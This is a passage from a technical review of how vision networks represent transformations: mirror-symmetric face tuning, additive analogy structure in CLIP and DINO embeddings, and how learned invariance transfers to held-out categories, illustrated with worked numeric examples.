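Squaring removes the sign, so neurons with even or odd weights respond equally to the two mirrored pictures, unlike a neuron with the weights in the last row. This argument depends on the learning rule. When Leibo and colleagues replaced it with independent component analysis, another way of learning patterns from the same faces, the tuning was no longer mirror-symmetric.

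The two accounts make different predictions. A model that uses Oja's rule must be trained on rotating examples of a category to learn its views, whereas a convolutional network trained on digits can respond symmetrically to faces. Leibo and colleagues' model is symmetric only about the centre of the picture, while trained convolutional networks show the tuning across the visual field, as AL neurons roughly do. Leibo and colleagues do have a proof, while Farzmahdi and colleagues rely on experiments to show that training makes the maps equivariant. Leibo and colleagues also wrote that existing models, including deep networks, failed to produce this tuning, but the later experiments on AlexNet contradict that claim.

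### Turning, nodding and tilting

If reflection explains the tuning, the tuning should appear only when opposite head movements produce mirrored pictures. Turning left and right does this, but nodding up and down doesn't, because the top and bottom of a face look different. Zhu, Watson and colleagues tested this prediction in *View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks* (2025), using VGG-Face, a network trained to identify people. They showed it photographs of 15 people, taken on two occasions, and measured how similar its responses to different views were. They then compared these similarities with two patterns, one in which similarity depends only on how close two views are and another in which opposite views also count as similar.

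| Movement | Range either way | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left and right | 90° | Specific to the view | Mirror-symmetric |
| Nodding up and down | 30° | Specific to the view | Specific to the view |
| Tilting in the picture plane | 90° | Both patterns | Mainly mirror-symmetric |

The absence of symmetry for nodding supports the reflection account, since a network that had only learned to ignore the direction of a movement should show symmetry for nodding too. The comparison would have been fairer if the turns had been limited to 30 degrees, as the nods were. Tilting rotates the flat picture, and tilting a front view left and right does produce mirror images. Zhu and colleagues attribute the early symmetry for tilting mostly to the 90-degree tilts, where both pictures show a face lying on its side. At that stage, the network may be responding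 only to the horizontal shape.

Like many image networks, VGG-Face was trained on photographs and their mirrored copies with the same labels, which directly rewards a network for ignoring reflection. Its result is consistent with the result for the mirrored digits, but it can't show that a network would learn the symmetry without mirrored copies. The CIFAR-10 network is better evidence for that.

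The symmetric responses still carried information about identity. In the fully connected layers, the gap between pairs showing the same person and pairs showing different people was largest when the two views were the same or mirrored. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the symmetry helps recognition. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether removing the symmetry makes recognition worse. Farzmahdi and colleagues point out that other models reach view invariance without this symmetric intermediate stage.

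In people, Zhu and colleagues tested only the effect of turning the face. They asked 69 participants to rate how similar the faces looked in 300 pairs of pictures, and the ratings matched the network's fully connected layers more closely than its convolutional layers. Brain scans of 25 people from an earlier experiment showed view-specific patterns in early visual areas and mirror-symmetric patterns in higher areas that overlapped the occipital face area.

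Other studies disagree about where mirror-symmetric responses occur in the human brain. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* cites one that found them in the fusiform face area but not in the occipital face area. It also cites arguments that simple image properties could explain such results. For example, a photograph and its mirror image have the same overall brightness and contrast, so a brain area sensitive only to those properties would respond equally to both. Farzmahdi and colleagues matched brightness and contrast across their renderings, which makes this explanation less likely for the networks.

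### Four pairs out of 36

Nine views of a face form 36 pairs, and only four are mirror pairs. The derivation predicts equal responses for those four. For the rest, it relates changes on one side of the face to changes on the other. Turning from the front to the left profile should change a pooled response exactly as turning to the right profile does, but the derivation can't predict the change itself. It therefore gives no rule for how the response changes when an object turns by 20 degrees. This is compatible with Jagadeesh and colleagues' result that their networks failed to predict the camera's position for a new object.

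Leibo and colleagues explain the difference in terms of groups. If a head is symmetric, pictures of it turning divide into mirror pairs, with the front view paired with itself. The group made up of reflection and the identity acts on each pair, whereas rotations in depth don't act as a group on the pictures. The derivation uses only the reflection group and doesn't explain the rest of the rotation.

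The reflection explanation also requires a symmetric object. Turning a left shoe never produces the mirror image of its picture, because the mirror image shows a right shoe. Reflection invariance can even be a handicap with asymmetric objects. A layer that responds identically to every picture and its mirror image can't solve Mason and colleagues' mental rotation task, in which the network has to distinguish a turned block figure from a mirrored one.

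Even faces are only roughly symmetric, since hair may part on one side and light often comes from one direction. The two profiles in real photographs therefore aren't exact mirror images, so even an exactly reflection-equivariant network with perfect pooling would respond slightly differently to them. *Mirror-Fusion Attention for Reflection-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) warns that making a network strictly invariant to reflection may remove useful differences between left and right.

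## Do networks represent body shape and category changes systematically?

Unlike reflection, a category swap or a change in snout length follows no rule on pixels, so any regularity has to show up in the responses themselves. One way to look for it is an analogy between four pictures: a dog and a human facing left, and a dog and a human facing right. If the network represents the change from dog to human in a regular way, its response might change by the same list of numbers in both cases:

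*f*(human, left) − *f*(dog, left) = *f*(human, right) − *f*(dog, right)

The idea comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

### Four pictures and a remainder

The additive model splits each response into four terms:

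*f*(*c*, *t*) = *m* + *a*(*c*) + *b*(*t*) + *r*(*c*, *t*)

Here *c* is the category and *t* is the direction the figure faces. *m* is the average response to all the pictures, *a* is the category's contribution, *b* is the direction's contribution, and *r* is the remainder. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that the analogy holds exactly when the responses are a sum of separate terms for category and direction, with no remainder, and that simple averages give the closest additive approximation.

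Suppose a network has two features and responds as follows:

| | Facing left | Facing right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (8, 2) | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Human | (2, 4) | (4, 6) | (3, 5) |
| Average | (5, 3) | (5, 5) | (5, 4) |

The overall average *m* is (5, 4). Dogs average (7, 3), so *a*(dog) is (2, −1). Left-facing pictures average (5, 3), so *b*(left) is (0, −1). These three terms add up to (7, 2) for the dog facing left. The actual response is (8, 2), which leaves a remainder of (1, 0).

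Replacing the dog with the human changes the response by (−6, 2) when both face left and by (−2, 2) when both face right. Only the second feature passes the analogy test, because it changes by the same amount whichever way they face. With two categories and two directions, the gap between the two changes is always four times the size of the remainder.

Researchers often report *R*², the share of the variation around the average response that the additive terms explain. In this example *R*² is high, at 0.86, but the change from dog to human measured in left-facing images poorly predicts the response to the right-facing human. Adding that change to the response for the right-facing dog gives (0, 6), while the actual response is (4, 6). This error is larger than the error from assuming that the dog and the human produce the same response.

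A small design also inflates *R*². If the four responses were unrelated random vectors, the additive terms would still explain two thirds of the variation on average. With ten categories and ten poses, they would explain only 18%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of an untrained network.

### Adding a vector or exchanging neurons

A network that passes the analogy test is regular, but in a different way from the curve detectors. Suppose a transformation exchanges the activations within a feature family, and write *P* for the exchange and *I* for the rule that leaves everything in place. The response changes by

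*P* *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) = (*P* − *I*) *f*(*x*)

This change depends on the input *x*. In the additive model with no remainder, turning a dog into a human adds *a*(human) − *a*(dog), whichever way the dog faces.

The four imaginary curve detectors show how much this matters. After a quarter turn, they change as follows:

| Curve before the turn | Response before | Response after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
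| 0° | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.7, 0.7, 0.2, −0.2 |
| 90° | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.7, 0.7, 0.2 |
| 180° | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.7, 0.7 |
| 270° | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, −0.7 |

The family is exactly equivariant, but a quarter turn produces changes that all differ and average to zero. The best single vector for a quarter turn is therefore the zero vector.

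An exchange of neurons can still pass the analogy test under one condition. The changes for two inputs *x* and *x*′ are equal if

*P*[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)] = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

In words, the exchange must not affect whatever distinguishes the two inputs. For the dog and the human, this depends on how the network represents direction. It could have separate neurons for category and direction, or one neuron for each combination:

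| Picture | Neurons for dog, human, left, right | Neurons for dog-left, dog-right, human-left, human-right |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, left | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Human, left | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Change | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog, right | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Human, right | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Change | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 1 |

In both networks, swapping each dog neuron with its human counterpart perfectly predicts the new response, but only the network with separate neurons passes the analogy test.

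InceptionV1 has distinct detectors for dog heads facing left and right, so it partly resembles the network with combined neurons. That layer would fail the test even if every one of those detectors had a perfect human counterpart, so a failure would not refute Olah and colleagues' claim about human and dog versions of a feature. In a later layer that responds equally to both directions, the two changes would match simply because direction has no effect. The test is most informative in layers where both category and direction affect the response.

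The additive model is connected to groups. Trager and colleagues show that if the component vectors are sufficiently independent, relabelling the categories corresponds to applying a linear rule to the responses. With only two categories, *a*(human) is the negative of *a*(dog), so exchanging the labels reverses the sign of the category term. Applying this rule twice restores the original responses, as a swap should, but the rule need not exchange any neurons. The result also concerns labels, and leaves open whether swapping the animals in real pictures forms a group.

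### Drawing the answer to an analogy

Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, trained networks to draw the fourth picture of an analogy. An encoder converted the first three pictures, *A*, *B* and *C*, into vectors, and a decoder drew the answer from a new vector. In the simplest version, the new vector was

*f*(*C*) + *f*(*B*) − *f*(*A*)

The researchers pointed out that this version has trouble with rotation. Turning an object far enough returns it to its starting position, but repeatedly adding the same vector never leads back to the starting point. They therefore tried two versions in which the change also depended on *f*(*C*). One multiplied *f*(*B*) − *f*(*A*) by *f*(*C*), which gives a change similar in form to (*P* − *I*)*f*(*x*). The other calculated the change with a small additional network.

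They compared the three on drawings of four shapes in eight colours, at various sizes, positions and angles. The table gives the squared pixel error after applying the same change once and four times:

| Change | Times applied | Vector addition | Multiplication | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 8.39 | 8.04 | 1.98 |
| Rotation | 4 | 21.5 | 14.2 | 2.87 |
| Scaling | 1 | 5.57 | 4.36 | 3.97 |
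| Scaling | 4 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Translation | 1 | 5.44 | 4.24 | 3.84 |
| Translation | 4 | 7.45 | 6.90 | 4.61 |

The small network helped with rotation far more than with the other changes. The multiplicative version can in principle represent rotation too, but it did badly, and Reed and colleagues suspect this is because such models are hard to train.

They also transferred animations, such as walking or casting a spell, between 672 video-game characters with different body types, hair and armour. On characters left out of training, vector addition had an average error of 56.0. A version that kept identity and pose in separate parts of the vector had an error of 56.5, which fell to 23.0 when the researchers gave it labels for the characters' attributes. These analogies changed the pose and kept the body the same, so they don't test a change of body shape. The researchers trained the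 networks on analogies, so the results also don't show what a classifier learns from labelled photographs.

*VISALOGY* (Sadeghi, Zitnick and Farhadi, 2015) did test a classifier, AlexNet, using 1,393 computer models of chairs, each seen from 31 directions. It asked 10,000 questions such as which picture shows chair *C* after the same turn that takes chair *A* from one view to another. The method chose the picture whose difference from the starting picture of *C*, measured in the network's features, was closest in direction to the difference between the two pictures of *A*. With AlexNet's features, it tended to choose chairs in the style of *A* instead of *C*. Training AlexNet further to classify viewpoints helped, but a version trained on analogies did much better. We would expect AlexNet's poor result if its features followed no rule for viewpoint, but also if they followed a rule like the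 one for the curve detectors.

### Adding beards and glasses

Vector arithmetic works better for some changes to faces. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) edited photographs using VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet and never on face editing. To give a man a moustache, they averaged the network's responses to photographs of men with moustaches, subtracted the average for men without them, and added a multiple of this difference to the response for the original photograph. They then adjusted the pixels until the network produced the new response.

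In a blind comparison, 136 people chose between pictures edited by feature interpolation and pictures from AEGAN, a system trained specifically to generate and edit faces. The pictures showed six changes, including glasses, smiling and ageing, on 38 faces. People preferred feature interpolation by about 12 to 1 overall, with ratios ranging from 4.6 to 1 for ageing to 38 to 1 for glasses.

No general rule describes these changes in pixels either, so this is some of the best early evidence that a classifier's responses can change in a simple way under such a transformation. But the method computed a separate vector for each man, using the average of the 100 most similar photographs with the attribute and the average of the 100 most similar without it. This procedure works even if the right vector varies gradually from face to face, whereas the additive model requires the same vector for every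 man.

The participants also judged only whether one edited picture looked better than another. Nobody photographed the same men before and after they grew moustaches and measured how far the predicted responses were from the real ones. Upchurch and colleagues warn that the vector picks up any other difference between the two sets of photographs. If the men with moustaches are older, the edit also ages the face. The method also needs closely aligned pictures, and some edited shoes had ghostly double outlines because their shapes didn't line up.

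### Sums in CLIP and DINO

CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, represents each picture or caption as a vector called an embedding. Much of Trager and colleagues' evidence comes from the embeddings of text. They plotted the embeddings of phrases that combined "big" or "small", "cat" or "dog", and "eating" or "drinking", and the eight points roughly formed a box with parallel edges. The step from cat to dog was therefore similar whatever the animal's size or activity. Shared wording could explain some of this, but the single words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" also formed a regular shape.

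To test whether the approximation was useful, they used it to classify photographs from MIT-States, each labelled with an attribute and an object. They replaced 28,175 caption embeddings, one for each attribute-object pair, with sums of vectors drawn from a set of 360. Accuracy at identifying the full pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a collection of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Ignoring the remainder therefore did little harm to accuracy, though CLIP was poor at both tasks to begin with.

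Trager and colleagues also explain why CLIP might learn such sums. CLIP turns similarity scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which converts a sum of scores into a product of probabilities. Its caption embeddings are therefore additive exactly when the model treats factors such as animal and activity as independent given the picture.

More recent evidence comes from images. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested CLIP, the similar network SigLIP, and DINO on several image collections, including PUG-Animal, a set of computer-generated pictures of animals. They calculated an average vector for each value of each property, then tried to reconstruct the response to each image by adding the vectors for its property values. Before doing this, they removed parts of the responses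 that linear classifiers didn't need to identify these properties, and rescaled the rest so that a few directions couldn't dominate the score.

The trained networks reached an *R*² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for networks with random weights, so the additive terms explain roughly half of the variation, and only part of that comes from training. Training also made the vectors for different properties more nearly perpendicular, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.32 to between 0.09 and 0.12. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, a network whose properties can be read linearly in every new combination must be exactly additive, with perpendicular differences, a structure that current networks only partly match.

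A remainder isn't necessarily a flaw. Imagine a picture with a dog facing left beside a human facing right. If each figure's vector were just a category term plus a direction term, the whole picture would have the vector

*a*(dog) + *b*(left) + *a*(human) + *b*(right)

A perfectly additive network of this kind would give exactly the same vector to a picture of a dog facing right beside a human facing left as to a picture with the two directions swapped. The vector wouldn't show which of them faces which way.

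Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied this problem with coloured objects and found that the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of one vector per object. On one set of computer-generated scenes, this sum fit CLIP's embeddings with an *R*² of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for an untrained network. CLIP is much less regular in how it builds an object's vector from its colour and shape, and the relationship varied so much between combinations that a simple network couldn't reproduce it. Small transformers trained from scratch with enough examples did learn a rule that worked for new objects, which multiplied the properties' contributions as well as adding them.

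They also edited the embeddings, which comes close to a category swap. They subtracted the vector for one object, added the vector for a version that differed in colour or another property, and checked whether the result matched the embedding of the intended scene. In simple scenes of geometric solids, this worked every time for CLIP. In the computer-generated scenes mentioned above, it worked 86% of the time for CLIP and 48% for DINO. These figures rose to 94% and 76% when they used a separate vector for each position an object could occupy. An object's contribution therefore depends on its position, especially in DINO, and *r* measures this kind of interaction.

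A category swap may also need more than one direction. *IP-Composer* (2025) generates pictures by combining CLIP embeddings. Its developers find a small set of directions for a concept and write *Q* for the operation that keeps only the part of an embedding along those directions. To put the concept from one picture into another, they compute

*e*(new) = *e*(original) − *Q* *e*(original) + *Q* *e*(concept)

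In a dog-for-human swap, the second picture would supply the particular human, so the change would depend on both individuals. Everything outside the concept's directions would stay the same. Broad concepts such as "animals" usually worked better with more directions than specific ones such as "dog breeds". This fits the idea that adding one fixed vector can't turn one species into another, though pleasing pictures are weak evidence about the embeddings because the image generator can hide mistakes.

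Other work finds directions without choosing a swap in advance. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on four networks, including CLIP and SigLIP. The autoencoders reconstructed embeddings better than other linear methods. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) separates CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings into groups of directions for different concepts, which makes it easier to search for pictures by a single concept. Both results show that sums of directions describe these embeddings well, but they don't imply that the analogy holds, because one direction could stand for "dog facing left" and another for "dog facing right", as in the network with combined neurons.

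### Men and monkeys

In *VASR*, Bitton, Yosef and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct test of a category swap on ordinary photographs. They took photographs annotated with what is happening, who is doing it and with what, and looked for pairs that differed in one respect, such as a man in one picture and a monkey in the other. In their main example, a man on a rope swing becomes a monkey on a rope swing, and the question is what a man who feels cold should become. The right answer is a picture of a cold monkey.

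Each question had four candidate answers. The researchers applied vector arithmetic to the features of several image networks and chose the candidate closest to the result. Accuracy was about 86% when the wrong candidates were random. It fell to about 53% when they resembled the right answer, compared with 90% for people and 25% for guessing.

The easier version is a weak test of analogy, because a random photograph probably contains neither a monkey nor anyone who looks cold. In the harder version, two of the wrong answers show no monkey and the third shows a monkey in a different situation. A method that worked out only that the answer must show a monkey would narrow the choice to two pictures and guess correctly half the time. If most questions are built this way, 53% is hardly better than the score a method would get by recognising only the new category.

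The photographs also differ in ways the annotations don't record. Bitton and colleagues removed many ambiguous pairs, but the man and the monkey on the swing are still in different poses, in front of different trees. A network could represent the swap quite systematically and still get a question wrong because of these differences.

Systems that answer questions in words have similar problems. *VisAnalog* (2026) tested them by showing three pictures and asking a question about the missing fourth. GPT-o3's accuracy fell from 77.4% when the change involved one step to 30.7% when it involved four, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 71.2% to 29.3%. Two people who answered 40 of the questions got all the one-step questions right and 90% of the others. The systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. Accuracy on this test also depends on verbal reasoning and can't show whether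 the image features change by a fixed vector.

### Spiders, helicopters and faces

The closest evidence on body shape concerns broad differences between objects. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) used AlexNet to explain how monkeys' IT cortex is organised. According to BSPL's 2021 summary of the same title, the researchers used 51 objects from six categories, each seen from 24 directions. They reduced the responses of AlexNet's first fully connected layer to their principal components.

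The first two components form a map of objects, with one direction roughly separating animals from inanimate things and another separating compact, rounded shapes from spiky ones. Different parts of IT respond to different regions of the map. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Bao found a previously unexplained group of cells that responded strongly to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which all have thin protruding parts, and hardly at all to round, smooth objects such as faces. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* later placed 1,593 pictures on the same two AlexNet components and used the map to study cells in another species.

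So AlexNet has a shape direction that applies to very different objects and seems to matter in the brain too. A long snout is a protruding part, so lengthening a dog's snout might move the response towards the spiky end of the map. This is a guess, partly because a spider differs from a face in colour, texture and number of parts as well as outline. Principal components also describe the largest differences in any set of responses, so finding them doesn't show that one change has the same effect on every animal.

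The analogy test for body shape would require rendered or edited animals. For a pug and a beagle, an experimenter could compare

*f*(pug, long snout) − *f*(pug, short snout) with *f*(beagle, long snout) − *f*(beagle, short snout)

None of the experiments above does this. Nobody appears to have run such a test on the snout units or the human and dog units in InceptionV1 either, so it is unknown whether their responses follow an additive rule, an exchange or neither.

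Morphs, pictures that change gradually from one form to another, could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an experimenter lengthens a snout in five equal steps. The additive model with a constant step predicts a rate code, in which each neuron's activation rises or falls steadily. With a place code, activity would pass between detectors for different snout lengths, so the response would follow a bent path and no single vector would describe every step.

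A morph from a dog to a human could reveal a third pattern, in which the response hardly changes for most of the sequence and then jumps when the figure starts to look human. That would suggest a boundary between categories more than a continuous scale. Researchers would have to design the intermediate creatures, and comparing several morphs between the same dog and human would show how much the result depends on the design.

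### The same parts, or the same background

Even a successful analogy could have a simpler explanation, which is that the network just adds up the features it finds in the picture. A dog has fur, a muzzle and paws, and a human has bare skin, a flat face and hands. If a layer counts such features regardless of their position, replacing the dog with the human removes one set and adds the other, which changes the response by the same vector whichever way the figures face. The analogy then holds even though no human feature corresponds to any particular dog feature.

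Two feature visualisations could also look like dog and human versions of one thing because dogs and humans look similar. Both have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, and a head joined to a body, so detectors that developed separately for each species would produce similar pictures.

Cutting the figures into pieces and rearranging them could test this explanation. If the layer only counts parts, scrambling both the dog and the human should leave the change between them about the same. If the layer has matching dog and human versions of something like a head on a neck, scrambling should disrupt both versions. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit seems to depend on where the parts are, but there is no comparable evidence for the human and dog units.

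Backgrounds can produce a false analogy even more easily. Suppose the dogs in a collection mostly stand on grass and the humans mostly on pavement. A network that responds only to the ground would show the same change from dog to human in the left-facing and right-facing pictures, and would pass the test perfectly. CLIP does rely on backgrounds to some extent. Trager and colleagues report results on Waterbirds, a collection that shows land birds and water birds against both land and water. CLIP classified 84.4% of the pictures correctly overall, but only 45.3% in the worst combination of bird and background. Averaging the caption embeddings over the two backgrounds raised the worst-case accuracy to 64.6%.

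Using the same background for the dog and the human removes this problem, but varying the background as the second factor in the analogy creates another. Replacing a pasted dog with a human of similar outline changes almost the same pixels by the same amounts, whether the background is grass or snow. Raw pixels would therefore come close to passing the test, which may be one reason why networks with random weights get an *R*² well above zero. Facing direction is a harder test for pixels because the changes occur in mirrored places.

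An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for regularities that come from the pixels, but it can't test the explanation based on parts, because only a trained network has detectors for fur and hands. It would also help to compare the dog with a furry toy of the same shape, which has most of the same parts but belongs to a different category, and with a shaved dog, which changes only the texture. If the dog-to-human vector mostly reflects the loss of fur, shaving the dog should move the response much of the way towards the human.

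## Does what a network learns about a transformation carry over to new categories?

Suppose the photographs used to train a network show mugs from every side but chairs only from the front. The network should still recognise a chair from behind if it has learned a general rule for viewpoint, but the back of a chair will be unfamiliar if it has only stored how each kind of object looks from each side. Researchers can test this in a finished network using held-out objects. They can also control the training images, so that they know which versions of each category the network could have learned from. Most of these experiments measure invariance, often of the final label, so they give only indirect evidence about feature families.

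### Thousands of one character, five of another

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether invariance learned from common categories carries over to rare ones. They made three versions of a set of handwritten Japanese character images in 49 classes, rotating each image by a random angle in the first, changing the background brightness in the second, and thickening or thinning the strokes in the third. They altered each training image only once, so a class with five images showed at most five angles.

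They then removed images so that class sizes fell steeply from the largest class to the smallest. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training images, the next had about a quarter as many, and the smallest had five. They repeated this with 30 different orderings of the classes, so the results don't depend on which characters were rare.

To measure invariance, they compared the probabilities *P* that a network gave to an image *x* and to an altered version *x*′, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

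*D* = Σⱼ *P*(*j* | *x*) log [*P*(*j* | *x*) / *P*(*j* | *x*′)]

The sum runs over the classes *j*. If the alteration changes nothing, *D* is 0. With two classes, a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a *D* of about 0.23.

For all three alterations, the average divergence was higher for smaller classes. A network could be nearly invariant to rotation for common characters but much less so for rare ones, although rotation works the same way on both. To test whether the cause was a shortage of handwritten examples, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of altered copies. The trend remained, so the variety of alterations within a class seems to matter most. Drawing rare classes more often later in training reduced the gap but didn't close it, since repeating an image adds no new angles.

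Their remedy was to learn the alterations from the data. They trained a second network, without class labels, to turn an image into varied versions of itself, and used it to alter training images from the small classes. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over classes. The last column shows what happened when the researchers applied the true alteration instead, which they could do only where they had created it:

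| Images | Resampling only | With learned alterations | With the true alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | – |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | – |

The learned alterations worked better than the true one for background brightness. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the second network had also learned natural variation in the handwriting, which would account for part of the gain. The method made invariance more even across classes, though it reduced invariance for the largest classes. It brought no gain on iNaturalist, a collection with 8,142 species. The researchers didn't try it on the rotated characters because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate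 images.

Even so, the second network produced convincing variations of characters from the smallest class. The training images therefore contained enough information to learn a transformation that works across classes, but ordinary classification training didn't lead the classifier to use it.

### Invariance on objects outside the training set

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*. They pasted photographs of objects onto pictures of nature and applied 18 kinds of alteration, including rotation, blur and changes of hue. Each object was its own class. For each kind of alteration, they trained one network to recognise the objects despite it.

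They then measured the sensitivity of the features just before the classification step, which is the average distance between responses to two pictures that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between responses to two random pictures. A value of 0 means perfect invariance.

| Test images | Trained on the same alteration | Trained on a different alteration | Trained without alterations |
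|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Patterns of random pixels | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects, but only weakly to random patterns. The researchers also trained networks on random patterns, and the invariance these networks learned carried over about equally well to new patterns and to photographs of objects. Their sensitivity was about a third lower in both cases than that of networks trained on patterns without alterations (0.44 versus 0.69 on new patterns, and 0.24 versus 0.35 on photographs).

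One reason these results look so different from those of Zhou and colleagues may be the number of classes that show the full range of the alteration. In the character collections, a few classes held most of the images, while Speicher and colleagues showed every training object in many versions. An alteration that affects many different objects in the same way may be harder to learn separately for each object.

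The measures also differ. The final probabilities for a rare character depend on its features and on where the last step places the boundary between classes. Five examples may not be enough to place that boundary well, so the label could change even if the features are fairly invariant. Applying both measures to the same networks would distinguish between these explanations.

Invariance also affects how useful a network is for a new task. Speicher and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of one set of objects, then trained only a new last layer on images of other objects. Networks did much better if their original training had included the transformations in the new task. Including these transformations generally mattered more than the architecture or the number of training images. On CIFAR photographs, it mattered about as much as the architecture and no more than the number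 of images.

### A Thunderbird from the side

No formula applied to an image's pixels can produce the view from another direction, so a change of viewpoint is more like a change in snout length than a rotation or blur is. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name both an object's category and the direction the camera viewed it from. For example, if the training images show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, the test is whether the network can name both the car and the viewpoint when shown a Thunderbird from the side.

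The researchers arranged each collection of images in a grid, with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. One grid had five car models in realistic rendered streets, seen from five ranges of direction. Another had six kinds of toy vehicle photographed on a turntable from six directions. Two more had handwritten digits, with position or size in place of viewpoint. The researchers held out one square from every row and column for testing and trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining squares. They kept the total number of training images the same, so a network trained on more squares had fewer images from each.

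More variety clearly improved accuracy on the held-out squares but somewhat reduced it on new images from the squares used in training. The researchers checked that the improvement wasn't just due to the training viewpoints being closer to the missing ones.

They also compared one network that did both tasks with two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint. The separate networks did far better on the held-out squares with all five types of convolutional network tested. Doubling the single network's width hardly helped. On the trained squares, the single network did as well or slightly better, so an ordinary test would not have revealed its weakness.

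Madan and colleagues explain the difference by how specialised the neurons are. For a neuron that prefers one category, let *â* be its average activation for that category and *ā* its average for the others. They define

selectivity *S* = (*â* − *ā*) / (*â* + *ā*)

invariance *I* = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(*S* × *I*)

Two imaginary neurons illustrate the difference:

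| Neuron | Thunderbird, front | Thunderbird, side | Lancer, front | Lancer, side | *S* | *I* | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird from any side | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Thunderbird from the front | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The score works the same way for neurons that prefer a viewpoint and ignore the category. In the last convolutional layer, specialisation increased with the variety of the training images and was higher in the separate networks, as was accuracy on the held-out squares. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't directly alter the neurons' specialisation to see whether accuracy changed.

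A network can have separate neurons for category and viewpoint or one neuron for each combination, as in the example of dogs and humans facing left and right. If it has combined neurons, as InceptionV1 does for dog heads, it has no neuron for a combination missing from its training. A family of neurons for short-snouted and long-snouted heads would therefore help with an unfamiliar breed only if different breeds shared those neurons.

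The held-out squares are also an easier test than a new category, because every category and every viewpoint appeared somewhere in training. The networks learned from viewpoint labels, which InceptionV1 did not have.

### An upright 5

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, explain mathematically when a symmetry carries over to new categories. They first rotated images of handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all of them except the upright images of one digit, such as 5. A network that learns a general rule for rotation should still recognise an upright 5, because the other nine digits appear at all eight angles.

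A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer were all about as accurate on new images of the kinds used in training as on the training images, but considerably less accurate on the kind left out. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Using more angles did, but gradually, without a sudden improvement that would suggest the networks had learned rotation.

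The theory concerns networks with infinitely wide layers. Under standard assumptions, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from the labels of similar training images. The kernel, which measures similarity, depends on the network's architecture and stays fixed throughout training.

Take one image each of two digits, label the digits +1 and −1, and turn each image to *N* angles. Place the images in a ring so that the two digits alternate, and assume that the similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. If one image is missing, the error of the prediction for it is

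ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities and measures the strength of one pattern of variation around the ring. λ_N belongs to the pattern that changes sign at every step, as the labels do, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all the patterns. If the error is below 1, the prediction has the correct sign.

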